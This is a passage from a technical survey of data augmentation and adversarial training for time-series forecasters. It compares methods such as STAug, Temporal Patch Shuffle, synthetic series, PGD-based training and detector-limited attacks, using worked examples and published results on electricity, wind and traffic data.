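The rule "repeat the last four readings" forecasts both windows perfectly, so the new pair is a correct example of the same rule. The same is true of mixing. Swapping in another window's period-four wave of 0, 5, 0, −5 gives 11, 14, 11, 4 in both the history and the future. If only the history were masked, the training pair would be 11, 9, 11, 9 followed by 14, 9, 8, 9. The correct rule would have an MSE of 4.5 on that pair, and training would push the network away from it.

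The Fourier transform has a drawback here, because each wave runs through the whole window, across the boundary between history and future. Suppose that nothing happens until a spike in the last step of the horizon:

$$0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0\ \mid\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 8 .$$

Masking the period-two wave turns this into

$$1,\ -1,\ 1,\ -1\ \mid\ 1,\ -1,\ 1,\ 7 .$$

The history now contains a ripple caused by a spike that happens after the history ends. A network can learn to predict the spike from this ripple, which won't be present in live data. The ripple shrinks as the window grows. In a window of 192 steps, masking one wave leaves a ripple about 1% of the spike's height, though masking many waves leaves many ripples. The wavelet version in *Wave-Mask/Mix* masks and mixes short waves that each cover a limited stretch of time, which should keep most of this leakage near the spike.

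### Recombining and reordering pieces

STAug, which Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Towards Diverse and Coherent Augmentation for Time-Series Forecasting*, splits the joined sequence with empirical mode decomposition. This procedure separates a series into components ranging from fast oscillations to slow movements, and the components need not be regular waves. STAug multiplies each by a random weight between 0 and 2 and adds them up again. It then blends two such sequences, history with history and future with future:

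$$x' = \lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad y'=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2 .$$

The share $\lambda$ is drawn from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most new windows resemble one of the two originals. If the future depends linearly on the history, the blended future is exactly right for the blended history, because a linear rule that holds for both original windows also holds for their blend. This fails when the dependence is not linear. For example, if demand rises in both very hot and very cold weather, blending a hot week with a cold week produces a mild week with too much demand.

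Temporal Patch Shuffle works on the readings directly. Bakhshaliyev, Landwehr and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Reordering with Overlap Averaging*, give the procedure:

1. Join the history and the future.
2. Cut the sequence into overlapping patches, for example 32 steps long with a new one starting every 5 steps.
3. Rank the patches by variance and select a chosen share of them, starting with the calmest.
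4. Shuffle the selected patches among their positions.
5. Rebuild the sequence by averaging wherever patches overlap, and cut it into a new history and a new future.

The averaging avoids sudden jumps where two patches meet, but it also smooths the data. With the patches in step 2 and every patch shuffled, each new value is the mean of six or seven values from different moments in the window, so part of the daily cycle cancels out.

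The smoothing may explain why the shuffle can make prediction intervals too narrow. Bakhshaliyev and colleagues trained DLinear to output quantiles. On one hourly dataset of electricity transformer readings, the shuffle narrowed the 80% interval from 1.36 to 1.02, and the share of outcomes inside it fell from 79.1% to 73.9%. The forecasts scored better overall, but a planner who relies on the stated 80% would need to recalibrate the intervals.

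The same paper directly tests whether the future has to change along with the history. The team trained DLinear on four sets of transformer readings, two hourly (h1, h2) and two taken every 15 minutes (m1, m2), and averaged the clean MSE over horizons of 96 to 720 steps.

| Training data | h1 | h2 | m1 | m2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original windows only | 0.438 | 0.464 | 0.361 | 0.276 |
| Shuffle of history and future | 0.410 | 0.369 | 0.354 | 0.261 |
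| Shuffle of history only | 0.443 | 0.438 | 0.364 | 0.290 |

Shuffling only the history gave worse forecasts than no augmentation on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, it gave about a quarter of the improvement from shuffling both the history and the future.

### Searching for a policy

Each method has settings, and engineers can combine methods. An automatic policy search optimises the choice of transformations, their strength and how often each is applied. It trains the forecaster under a candidate policy, measures the error on the validation period, and uses the results to choose the next policy, usually stopping poor candidates early to save compute. Bakhshaliyev and colleagues ran a small search of this type, trying about 20 combinations of patch length, spacing and shuffled share for each task.

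A search of this kind optimises the validation score, so if the validation histories are clean, it will favour policies that lower error on clean inputs and can discard one that would have helped under faults. It can select for fault tolerance only if the validation histories are disturbed too.

### Clean error in side-by-side tests

Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues reported that STAug cut MSE by 28.2% and MAE by 18.0% on average, compared with the best rival augmentation on each of five datasets. Their only forecaster was Informer, a 2021 Transformer that does badly on these data, so STAug's large gain was a partial repair of a failing model. On the h2 transformer readings, Informer's MSE averaged over four horizons was 4.45 without augmentation and 2.83 with STAug. Always predicting the mean would typically give an MSE of about 1, and DLinear reached 0.464 without augmentation in later tests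 by Bakhshaliyev and colleagues, which used the same horizons and a slightly different split.

The later tests cover five other forecasters. The table gives the clean MSE averaged over seven datasets and four horizons, with five runs of each setting. For FrAug and the wavelet method, Bakhshaliyev and colleagues report the better of masking and mixing, which slightly favours both methods.

| Training data | TSMixer | DLinear | PatchTST | TiDE | LightTS |
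|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original windows only | 0.506 | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.535 | 0.744 |
| STAug | 0.540 | 0.733 | 0.548 | 0.630 | 0.855 |
| FrAug | 0.512 | 0.608 | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.729 |
| Wavelet masking or mixing | 0.509 | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.531 | 0.739 |
| Temporal Patch Shuffle | 0.489 | 0.549 | 0.491 | 0.519 | 0.613 |

STAug raised the error of all five, by between 6% and 18%, while FrAug changed it by no more than about 2% in either direction. *Dominant Shuffle* (2024), which proposes shuffling only the strongest frequencies, also reports higher errors with STAug, such as an increase in one forecaster's MSE from 0.381 to 0.428 on the h2 data at a horizon of 192 steps. However, on four road-traffic datasets with horizons of 12 to 48 steps, Bakhshaliyev and colleagues found PatchTST about as accurate with STAug as without it, or somewhat better.

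Temporal Patch Shuffle lowered the error of every forecaster, by 3% to 5% for TSMixer, PatchTST and TiDE, 11% for DLinear and 18% for LightTS. These results come from the method's inventors, as STAug's first results did, and independent results could again be less favourable. About 70% of DLinear's average gain comes from the exchange rate, weather and weekly influenza datasets, and the rest comes from the transformer readings. The influenza dataset has 629 training windows, compared with 8,545 for the hourly transformer data. In a timing test with TSMixer, the shuffle made each pass through the training data 78% slower, compared with 15% for frequency masking.

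### Added synthetic series

One can generate new series from a formula instead of transforming recorded windows. A generated history and its future are always consistent with each other because one process produces both, but that process may not resemble the one being forecast.

*Does Synthetic Data Help?* (Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson, 2026) tested this in 4,218 training runs with five forecasters and seven datasets. Its four generators each produce one kind of series: seasonal cycles with a trend, abrupt switches between regimes, slow undulations with long memory, or simulated financial volatility with sudden spikes. All networks take 96 steps as input and forecast 96 or 336.

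With the full real training set, adding synthetic series raised the clean error in 67% of trials. The average change in MSE with one synthetic window per real window depended heavily on the forecaster:

| Forecaster | Type | Change in clean MSE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | Convolutional | 2.3% lower |
| iTransformer | Transformer across series | 1.6% lower |
| SegRNN | Recurrent | 6.2% higher |
| PatchTST | Transformer, one series at a time | 8.1% higher |
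| DLinear | Linear, one series at a time | 19.2% higher |

Cazaux and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a model combines series. In their account, TimesNet and iTransformer can exploit the variety across synthetic channels, while a channel-independent model gets only data from the wrong distribution. The experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because the default generator drew every channel independently, leaving no relations between channels to learn. In a later test where channels shared common factors, though, the average harm fell from 9.1% to 6.5% on the transformer data.

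The results for Temporal Patch Shuffle also show that channel-independent models can benefit from augmentation. DLinear's error fell by 11% with reshuffled real windows and rose by 19% with generated ones, although the two studies used different history lengths and datasets. The generated windows probably raised the error because DLinear applies the same linear weights to every window. If half the training windows follow other dynamics, the fitted weights are a compromise between the two kinds. A larger network can more easily treat them differently.

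The choice of generator mattered for the same reason. Averaged over all five forecasters, every generator raised the error, by 10.5% for the seasonal one and 17.0% for the one with abrupt regime changes. The benchmark data are mostly smooth and seasonal, so the generators might rank differently on financial series.

Cazaux and colleagues also varied when they used synthetic data during training. Phasing it out gradually gave an error that differed by only 0.9% from that of a constant mixture. Dropping it all at once after five of the ten passes gave an MSE 23.6% above that of the constant mixture. They attribute this to the abrupt change in the data, though the remaining five passes may also have been too few for the network to recover.

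In tests by Cazaux and colleagues, augmentation rarely helped even when data were scarce, which is where it should help most. They kept 10% or 25% of the real training windows and added synthetic ones numbering between half and twice the original full set. At the 10% level, synthetic windows therefore outnumbered real ones by between 5 and 20 to 1. Adding them beat training on the reduced real data alone in 4 of 16 settings for TimesNet, 3 for iTransformer and fewer than 2 for each of the other three forecasters.

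The most striking case is TimesNet on weather data, where 10% of the real windows plus synthetic series gave an MSE of 0.2841, against 0.2850 for the full real dataset. This 0.3% gap is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds (0.4%), and the augmented figure is the best of three mixing ratios, so the result is better described as a tie. With 25% of the real windows, the MSE was 0.2814, a somewhat clearer gain of 1.3%.

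The benefit is larger when each series has only a few dozen readings. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026, *SynForecast*) trained a small network called NHITS entirely on generated series and compared it with the same network trained on real series from the M4 competition. Synthetic training gave errors 26% to 34% lower when each series had 16 quarterly, 36 monthly or 28 daily readings, but 7% to 17% higher with the full histories. Training on real series became more accurate at between 84 and 317 readings per series, depending on the data's frequency.

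On hourly data, training on synthetic series did worse than training on real data at every history length. Sprangers and colleagues traced most of the failure to the near absence of a daily cycle in the generated series. Adding daily and weekly cycles cut the network's error by 43% to 62%, and synthetic training then beat training on real data when only 96 readings were available. But a classical method, usually automatic exponential smoothing, had the lowest error in nine of the ten combinations of frequency and history length that the team compared, so a classical method is the first thing to try with very short histories.

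### Lower clean error and resistance to disturbance

These gains do not imply that the forecaster handles a faulty history any better. In the one-weight example, multiplying a reading and its future value by the same random factor $c$ changes the squared error to $c^2(wx-y)^2$, and the best weight is still 0.9. Blending pairs of windows, as STAug does, does not change the best weight either. The forecaster remains as sensitive to its input as before, so noise of variance 0.25 still doubles the error. Training with noise, by contrast, lowered the weight to 0.72. With limited data, augmentation may reduce overfitting and so make the network smoother, but this side effect would have to be measured.

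Transforming the history and future together encourages the wrong response to some faults. If the daily cycle is masked in both, the model is trained to predict no cycle when the history lacks one. But when a frozen sensor removes the cycle from the history, the town still uses more electricity by day than by night. The generator with abrupt regime changes has a similar effect, since its jumps are real and persist into the target. A network trained on such series learns to follow a jump, which is correct when a factory closes but wrong when a meter is miscalibrated.

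The published experiments do not establish how large these effects are. Bakhshaliyev and colleagues compare the methods by their error on undisturbed test histories. The "robustness study" by Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues measures how accuracy changes when only 10%, 20% or 50% of the exchange-rate data is available for training. Cazaux and colleagues place stress tests outside the scope of their paper. Sprangers and colleagues ran a stress test by adding a level shift of three standard deviations to generated monthly series. NHITS's error rose strongly when the shift fell inside the 18 readings it takes as input. However, the shift continued into the future, so it was a real change in the process, and none of the models tested had trained on augmented data.

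The same training run can use both joint transformation and simulated faults if the transformation comes first. Transforming history and future together yields a new, consistent pair, and the procedure then applies the fault to the new history alone. If the fault came first, the transformation would carry it into the target.

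## Adversarial training of a forecaster

Noise training minimises a forecaster's average error over random disturbances. Adversarial training minimises its error under the most damaging change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_i}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] .$$

The inner maximisation is the attack defined in the opening section, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs it finds. The worst $\delta$ depends on the current weights, so the attack has to run again after every weight update.

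### The training loop

No formula gives the worst $\delta$ for a neural network, so most training procedures approximate it with projected gradient descent:

1. Take a batch of windows and start from $\delta=0$ or from a random point within the budget.
2. Forecast from $x+\delta$ and measure the error against the true future. Compute the gradient of this error with respect to each reading, holding the weights fixed.
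3. Move every reading by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error: $\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})$.
4. Cut each $\delta_i$ back to the range from $-\varepsilon_i$ to $\varepsilon_i$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually between one and a hundred times.
6. Hold $\delta$ fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the error of the forecast from $x+\delta$, with the true future as the target.
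7. Take the next batch and search afresh.

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because each reading has its own limit, so the attacker gains by moving every reading as far as allowed, however small its influence. The projection can also enforce physical limits, such as keeping wind speed from falling below zero.

If the one-weight forecaster has $w=0.9$, the reading is 1 and the true next value is 1.1, the forecast is 0.9 and the squared error is 0.04. The forecast is too low, so the attack follows the gradient and lowers the reading to increase the error. With a limit of 0.5 on the total change and steps of 0.2, the reading goes to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4, which the projection raises to 0.5. The forecast is now 0.45 and the squared error is 0.42.

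If the true next value had been 0.7, the forecast would have been too high, and the attack would have raised the reading to 1.5. On the clean reading, these two windows pull the weight in opposite directions with equal force. After the attack, the second window's reading is three times as large as the first's, so it pulls the weight down three times as hard as the first pulls it up, and the weight shrinks.

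Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Ten steps per weight update therefore increase the computation needed for training roughly elevenfold.

### What a linear forecaster learns

For a linear forecaster and a single forecast step, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Write $r$ for the error on the clean history. Changing the readings by $\delta$ moves the forecast by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no reading may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible movement is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which the attacker reaches by moving each reading the full distance in the direction its weight dictates. The attacker then chooses the overall sign so that the movement adds to the existing error:

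$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\Big(y-\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta_i)\Big)^2=\Big(|r|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2 .$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use this identity in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* to study the defence without any inner search. Limiting the Euclidean norm of the changes gives the same formula, with the Euclidean norm of the weights in place of the sum of absolute weights. Their more general theorem covers any convex loss. For absolute error, the worst-case loss is $|r|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For a quantile loss, the attacker compares the largest upward and the largest downward shift of the forecast and picks the one that gives the larger loss.

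In the running example the errors are Gaussian, so the mean of $|r|$ is about 0.80 times their standard deviation $s$, where $s^2=(0.9-w)^2+0.19$. The average worst-case error is

$$s^2+1.60\,\varepsilon w s+\varepsilon^2w^2 .$$

At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst-case MSE is smallest at a weight of about 0.66. Compared with standard training, this weight lowers the worst-case MSE from 0.71 to 0.62 but raises the clean MSE from 0.19 to 0.25, so it reduces the average error only if attacks occur more than about 40% of the time. A single weight leaves little room for defence, since the forecaster can only increase or reduce its reliance on its one input.

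The weight is exactly zero once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.13 standard deviations. Noise training never reduces the weight to zero, because $0.9/(1+\sigma^2)$ is positive at any noise level. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that every linear regression has such a threshold, beyond which adversarial training sets all the input weights to zero.

With two readings, the defence also changes which reading the forecaster uses. The table extends the earlier two-reading example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ for each reading.

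| Training histories | Weight on present reading | Weight on previous reading | Sum of absolute weights | Worst-case MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Independent noise | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Shared offset | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Worst-case changes | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Spreading the weight over two readings helps against independent noise but not against an attacker who moves both readings the same way, so adversarial training puts all the weight on the more informative reading. The resulting forecaster has an MSE of 0.36 under independent noise, compared with 0.31 for the noise-trained forecaster. Under a shared offset it nearly matches the model trained on offsets, because the attacker's possible changes include any shared offset within the limit.

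The Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero, produces a similar pattern. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found the weights from adversarial training and the Lasso almost indistinguishable. The two methods behave differently when a model has more weights than training examples. For every $\varepsilon$ below a threshold, adversarial training then gives the same solution, which fits the training data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute weights. A model trained with too small an $\varepsilon$ therefore still fits the noise in its training data.

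The formula also stops working when the horizon has several steps, because the same change to the history affects every step. The change that most increases the error in the first forecast hour may reduce it in the fifth. Adding up the worst cases for each step gives only an upper limit on the total error, so even a linear forecaster needs the search.

### What the attack moves away from

An attack that uses the true future is stronger than a real one, because it adds to errors that nobody could have known in advance. The attack can instead push the forecast away from the model's forecast on the clean input, while training still updates the weights against the true future.

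In the linear case, upward and downward shifts in the forecast are equally good for the own-forecast attack. If the random start decides between them, the shift adds to the error as often as it reduces it, and the average squared error becomes $r^2+\varepsilon^2\big(\sum_i|w_i|\big)^2$. With one weight and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is the objective of noise training with variance 0.25, and the best weight is again 0.72. The attack needs a random start because the disturbed and clean forecasts are identical at $\delta=0$, so the gradient is zero and a search starting there would never move.

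A third kind of attack uses neither reference. Su and colleagues describe one, called ADJM, that pushes the forecast up or down. This suits a planner who loses far more from a forecast that is too low than from one that is too high, because training can concentrate on downward attacks.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. For a linear forecaster with a one-step horizon, this finds the worst perturbation of that size, because the gradient's signs do not change during the step. In a network they can change, so a single long step may overshoot a more damaging point. In image classification, networks trained against one long step sometimes become robust to that step but remain vulnerable to several short ones. Single-step training is still used in forecasting. *IdealTSF* (2025) adds single-step adversarial examples to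 training to make the forecaster less sensitive to small changes.

An exact search is also possible if the network is piecewise linear, as many simple ones are. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) finds the optimal attack within the budget by mixed-integer linear programming, using yes-or-no variables for the choice of linear piece. Adversarial training then cut the mean percentage error on attacked load data by more than half and raised it on clean data by only 1%.

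### A budget that varies over the history

A uniform limit treats a reading from three weeks ago like the one from an hour ago. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, give each reading its own limit $\alpha_i\varepsilon$, with $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. In their simpler versions, $\alpha_i$ falls linearly or exponentially with the age of the reading. In the adaptive version, which gives the method its name (adaptively scaled adversarial training),

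$$\alpha_i\;\propto\;\frac{|x_i|}{|g_i|},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to reading $i$. They rescale the values so that the largest is 1. Large readings may move further, on the assumption that they also differ more between the training and test periods. Dividing by the gradient keeps a few influential readings from dominating the loss, which could lead the network to overfit to them.

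This scaling is meant to improve accuracy on new data, but it models an attacker poorly, because an attacker would move the most influential readings furthest and ASAT restricts those the most. The rescaling also sets every limit relative to the least influential reading. If two readings are the same size but one has a gradient a thousand times smaller, the more influential one may move by only a thousandth of $\varepsilon$.

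Limits on single readings also describe timing errors badly. If a clock runs an hour late, the readings on a steep morning rise all change a lot, although the curve keeps its shape. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, measure the disturbance with an elastic distance, which compares two series after stretching and shifting them in time. They replace the hard limit with a penalty, so the attacker maximises the error minus a multiple of the distance and needs no projection. Computing the distance exactly takes time proportional to the square of the series length, so they estimate it from a sample of possible alignments. The method beat earlier defences in tests on time-series classification, and a forecaster could be trained with the same penalty.

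*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) attacks weather models, which take maps as well as sequences as input. It splits the disturbance into wavelet components over space and time and controls the size of each separately. The attack steers the forecast towards a chosen outcome while keeping the inputs close to the originals. Adversarial training could also set a separate budget for each component.

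### Clean windows and fine-tuning

Training on attacked windows alone gives the strongest defence and the highest clean error. Mixing in clean windows is usually a better bargain. For the one-weight forecaster with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the choices compare as follows:

| Training windows | Weight | Clean MSE | Worst-case MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
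| All attacked, away from own forecast | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| All attacked, away from true future | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The half-and-half mixture achieves about 85% of the reduction in worst-case error with about a third of the increase in clean error. Near its minimum, the worst-case error hardly changes with the weight, so the remaining 15% of the reduction brings about two-thirds of the increase in clean error.

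Zhang, Li and colleagues instead average the loss over the clean window and every intermediate stage of the search. With three steps, each window counts four times, once clean and three times with growing disturbances. This adds almost no compute, because the backward pass that finds the direction of the next step can also compute the gradient for the weights.

An engineer can also train a forecaster normally and then fine-tune it on attacked windows. This saves compute because the search for attacks runs only during fine-tuning. However, extra training can itself change the error on clean windows, which makes the effect of the defence hard to isolate. A fair comparison needs a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of extra training on clean windows.

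### Trading volume in Tokyo

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested ASAT on forecasts of trading volume for the large stocks in Tokyo's Topix 500 index. The forecaster takes prices and volumes from the last 12 time slots and from the same slot on the previous 20 days, and predicts the logarithm of the next slot's volume. They trained on 2017 data and tested on January and February 2018, running each setting five times. The table gives clean MSE.

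| Forecaster | Data | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | ASAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hourly | 0.227 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| LSTM | Hourly | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.220 |
| Transformer | Hourly | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Linear | Five-minute | 0.808 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| LSTM | Five-minute | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Transformer | Five-minute | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

ASAT lowered the clean error in all six cases. The gains were statistically significant for the linear model and the Transformer, but smaller than the variation between runs for the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the history one step at a time. On the five-minute data, the LSTM did worse with every training method the team used than a plain average of the last 20 days, which has an MSE of 0.700.

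As with noise training, these gains probably come from reduced overfitting. The linear model supports this explanation. When trained three times from different random starts, the ordinary version relied on different inputs each time, while the ASAT version consistently relied on recent slots. A weakness of the study is that Zhang, Li and colleagues split the 2017 windows at random into training and validation sets. Neighbouring windows share readings, so models that had memorised the data got misleadingly low validation errors, which were used to choose the best training checkpoint.

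For the Transformer, most of the improvement came from scaling the limits by the size of the reading. This scaling alone gave an MSE of 0.632 on the five-minute data, close to the full method's 0.626. Scaling by the gradient alone gave 0.662, slightly worse than standard adversarial training.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. In the main test, the attack could change each input by at most 0.001, and it raised the ordinary Transformer's MSE by 0.000068, or about a hundredth of a percent. ASAT cut this increase by about a third, to 0.000046, but an attack this small needs no defence. Under larger attacks, the ordinary networks were more sensitive than the 20-day average, and ASAT reduced their sensitivity to about that of the average.

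### Wind power

The clearest evidence of a large benefit comes from wind forecasting. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) applies adversarial training to two networks that predict generation over the next eight hours. An LSTM predicts the output of single Australian wind farms from the last 12 hours of output and a forecast of wind speed at the site. A convolutional network (CNN) predicts wind power output for all of Germany from maps of forecast wind speed.

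The attack changed only the wind speeds, by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit from the power curve of a common turbine, so that the change should never alter the turbine's true output by more than 10% of capacity. They ran 100 search steps for every training window and trained only on attacked windows. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) as a percentage of installed capacity. The noise column shows the error under the worst of 100 random disturbances of the same maximum size.

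| Forecaster | Training | Clean RMSE | Under noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Germany | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| CNN, Germany | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| LSTM, single farms | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| LSTM, single farms | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

Adversarial training took the German network from useless under attack to nearly normal, but raised its clean error by about a fifth. If the two RMSEs are weighted by how often each situation occurs, the defence lowers the average error when an attacker is active more than about 2.5% of the time. For the single farms, the clean error rose by 0.34 points and the error under attack fell by 0.31, so the hardened LSTM is the better choice only if attacks are going on more than half the time.

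Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the number of inputs, which could be right given the linear formula. The CNN reads five maps of 100 by 85 points for each forecast hour, which makes 42,500 wind speeds. The LSTM's attacker could change only eight. With many inputs, even tiny weights can add up to a large sum of absolute weights. If a linear forecaster gave all 42,500 inputs equal weight, an attack that moved every input by a fixed amount would shift the forecast about 206 times (the square root of 42,500) as far as random noise of that size typically does.

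The attacks used in training only tried to make the forecast as wrong as possible, but the adversarially trained CNN also resisted attacks that steered its forecast towards a chosen shape. Heinrich and colleagues score this resistance from 0 to 1, based on how much the attack harms accuracy and how well it reaches its target. For four target shapes, including a zigzag, adversarial training raised the average score from 0.01 or less to between 0.69 and 0.79. Attacks still succeeded on some windows.

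### Electricity demand and hard disks

Load forecasters also depend on external inputs, chiefly temperature. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) showed that changing temperature inputs by a few degrees could distort load forecasts enough to raise a power system's operating costs or force it to cut off customers. A perturbation budget in degrees is easy to justify to engineers, who know how large the errors in weather forecasts usually are.

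Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, report much larger gains: RMSE fell by 72% for a household's daily electricity use and by 95% for the remaining life of hard disks. They generated attacked copies of the training windows in advance, at several perturbation budgets, and trained LSTM networks on the enlarged datasets. This takes less compute than the loop above, but the copies target a fixed set of weights, so they may not exploit new weaknesses that the network develops during training.

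The percentages overstate the benefit of the defence because they compare the ordinary model's error under attack with the hardened model's error on clean data. For electricity, the ordinary model's RMSE under attack averages 0.291 over five attack budgets, while the hardened model's RMSE is 0.080 on clean data and 0.095 under attack. Comparing both models under attack gives a reduction of 67%. Hardening raised the RMSE on clean data only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.080.

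On the disks, the same correction changes almost nothing, because the hardened model's RMSE is 0.0129 on clean data and 0.0130 under attack. But its clean error is 82% below the ordinary model's 0.0715, which means that much of the improvement comes from a better fit rather than from resistance to attack. The target in this dataset is a countdown over a disk's last five days, and the network may have learned it largely without the sensor readings.

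Krishan and colleagues also tried perturbing the gradients inside each network layer during training, but this worked less well than perturbing the inputs on both datasets. On the disks, under the smallest single-step attack, models trained this way had an RMSE of 0.142 to 0.146, worse than the ordinary model's 0.124.

### An attacker limited by an alarm

All the budgets so far limit the size of the disturbance. An operator who already checks incoming data for anomalies may care more about what an attacker can do undetected. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, restrict adversarial training to attacks that avoid detection. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which summarises the history in a hidden state and updates that state at each step by a learned linear rule.

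The search follows the gradient as before. After each step, a detector computes a score for the disturbed data, and if the score passes the alarm threshold, the search undoes the step and stops. The operator sets the threshold by how many false alarms staff will tolerate, so the budget no longer depends on the units of the series. One detector is a small network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, and gives a high score when the reconstruction is poor. Another compares the readings with the forecaster's earlier predictions. Because the search stops at the first alarm, it can miss a stronger attack that approaches the threshold from another direction.

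Anand and Pappas first trained the forecaster on clean data, then fine-tuned it on attacked histories with the true future as the target. On one electricity customer's hourly consumption, they report that fine-tuning with the reconstruction detector gave a model about 10% more robust than fine-tuning with an ordinary size limit. They measure robustness as the MAE under attack divided by the size of the attack, which was 0.35 with the detector and 0.39 with the size limit. The detector version's MAE under attack was higher, at 225 against 154, because its attacks were 60% larger.

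Dividing by the attack size also favours the model that faced the larger attack, because its error without any attack is divided by a larger number. As a rough correction, subtracting each model's clean MAE of about 46 before dividing gives 0.28 for the detector version and 0.27 for the ordinary one, so the advantage disappears. Anand and Pappas do not report the original electricity model's error under attack, so the benefit of the fine-tuning itself is not measured for that model.

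They do give it for three other datasets, using the reconstruction detector:

| Data | Clean MAE, original | Clean MAE, fine-tuned | Attacked MAE, original | Attacked MAE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The attack did serious damage only on the traffic data, where it multiplied the original model's error by 5.7. Fine-tuning cut the error under attack by 5%, leaving it at 5.1 times the fine-tuned model's clean error. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect on either model.

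On river flow, the fine-tuned model is better in every condition. However, its clean error fell by 31% and its attacked error by only 16%, so its degradation rose from 1.14 to 1.37. Anand and Pappas attribute the lower clean error on the electricity data to reduced overfitting. The additional training could explain it equally well, and they report no results for a model fine-tuned on clean data, which would distinguish the two explanations.

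## Adversarial training when many series are forecast together

When a model combines many series, an attacker can spoil the forecast for one series by changing only the histories of others. This weakness is specific to channel-dependent models. Adversarial training for these models must also choose which series to perturb in each training window, because the PGD loop doesn't specify this.

### Indirect attacks

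Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, call this an indirect attack. Their example is an investor who moves the prices of several other shares to mislead the forecast for one. The attacker chooses a set $I$ of target series and a false value $a$ for their forecast, then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\hat y_I(x+\delta)-a\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_{i,t}|\le\eta,\quad \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\in I,\quad \text{at most } \kappa \text{ series altered.}$$

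The attacker can change each reading by at most $\eta$, as usual, and can alter at most $\kappa$ of the series. This second limit changes how a defence should be designed.

In the running example, the next value is 0.9 times the present one plus a shock. If ten sensors all report the present value and the forecaster gives each its own weight, clean training data determine only that the weights sum to 0.9, because all weights with that sum give the same forecast. An attacker who can alter $\kappa$ sensors by up to $\varepsilon$ each can move the forecast by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $\kappa$ largest absolute weights. The table gives the average worst-case MSE at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

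| Weights | No attack | One sensor altered | Two altered | All ten altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one sensor | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.09 on each sensor | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.066 on each sensor | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Training against one altered sensor at a time favours spreading the forecaster's weight across sensors, which here does not reduce accuracy on clean data. Training against ten altered sensors shrinks the sum of the weights to 0.66 but does not favour spreading them, because the attacker's effect depends only on the sum. The resulting forecaster does worse than the one with evenly spread weights in every column except the last. Real series are not copies of one another, so spreading the weight usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

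The defender also cannot tell from the data which series a model relies on most. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) intervened directly on the inputs of strong neural forecasters and ranked the other series by how much each model relied on them. The rankings agreed little between forecasters, or with how useful each series was under a controlled forecasting method. A list of influential series based on correlations, or on another model, may therefore miss the ones an attacker would use.

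### A generator that learns which series to disturb

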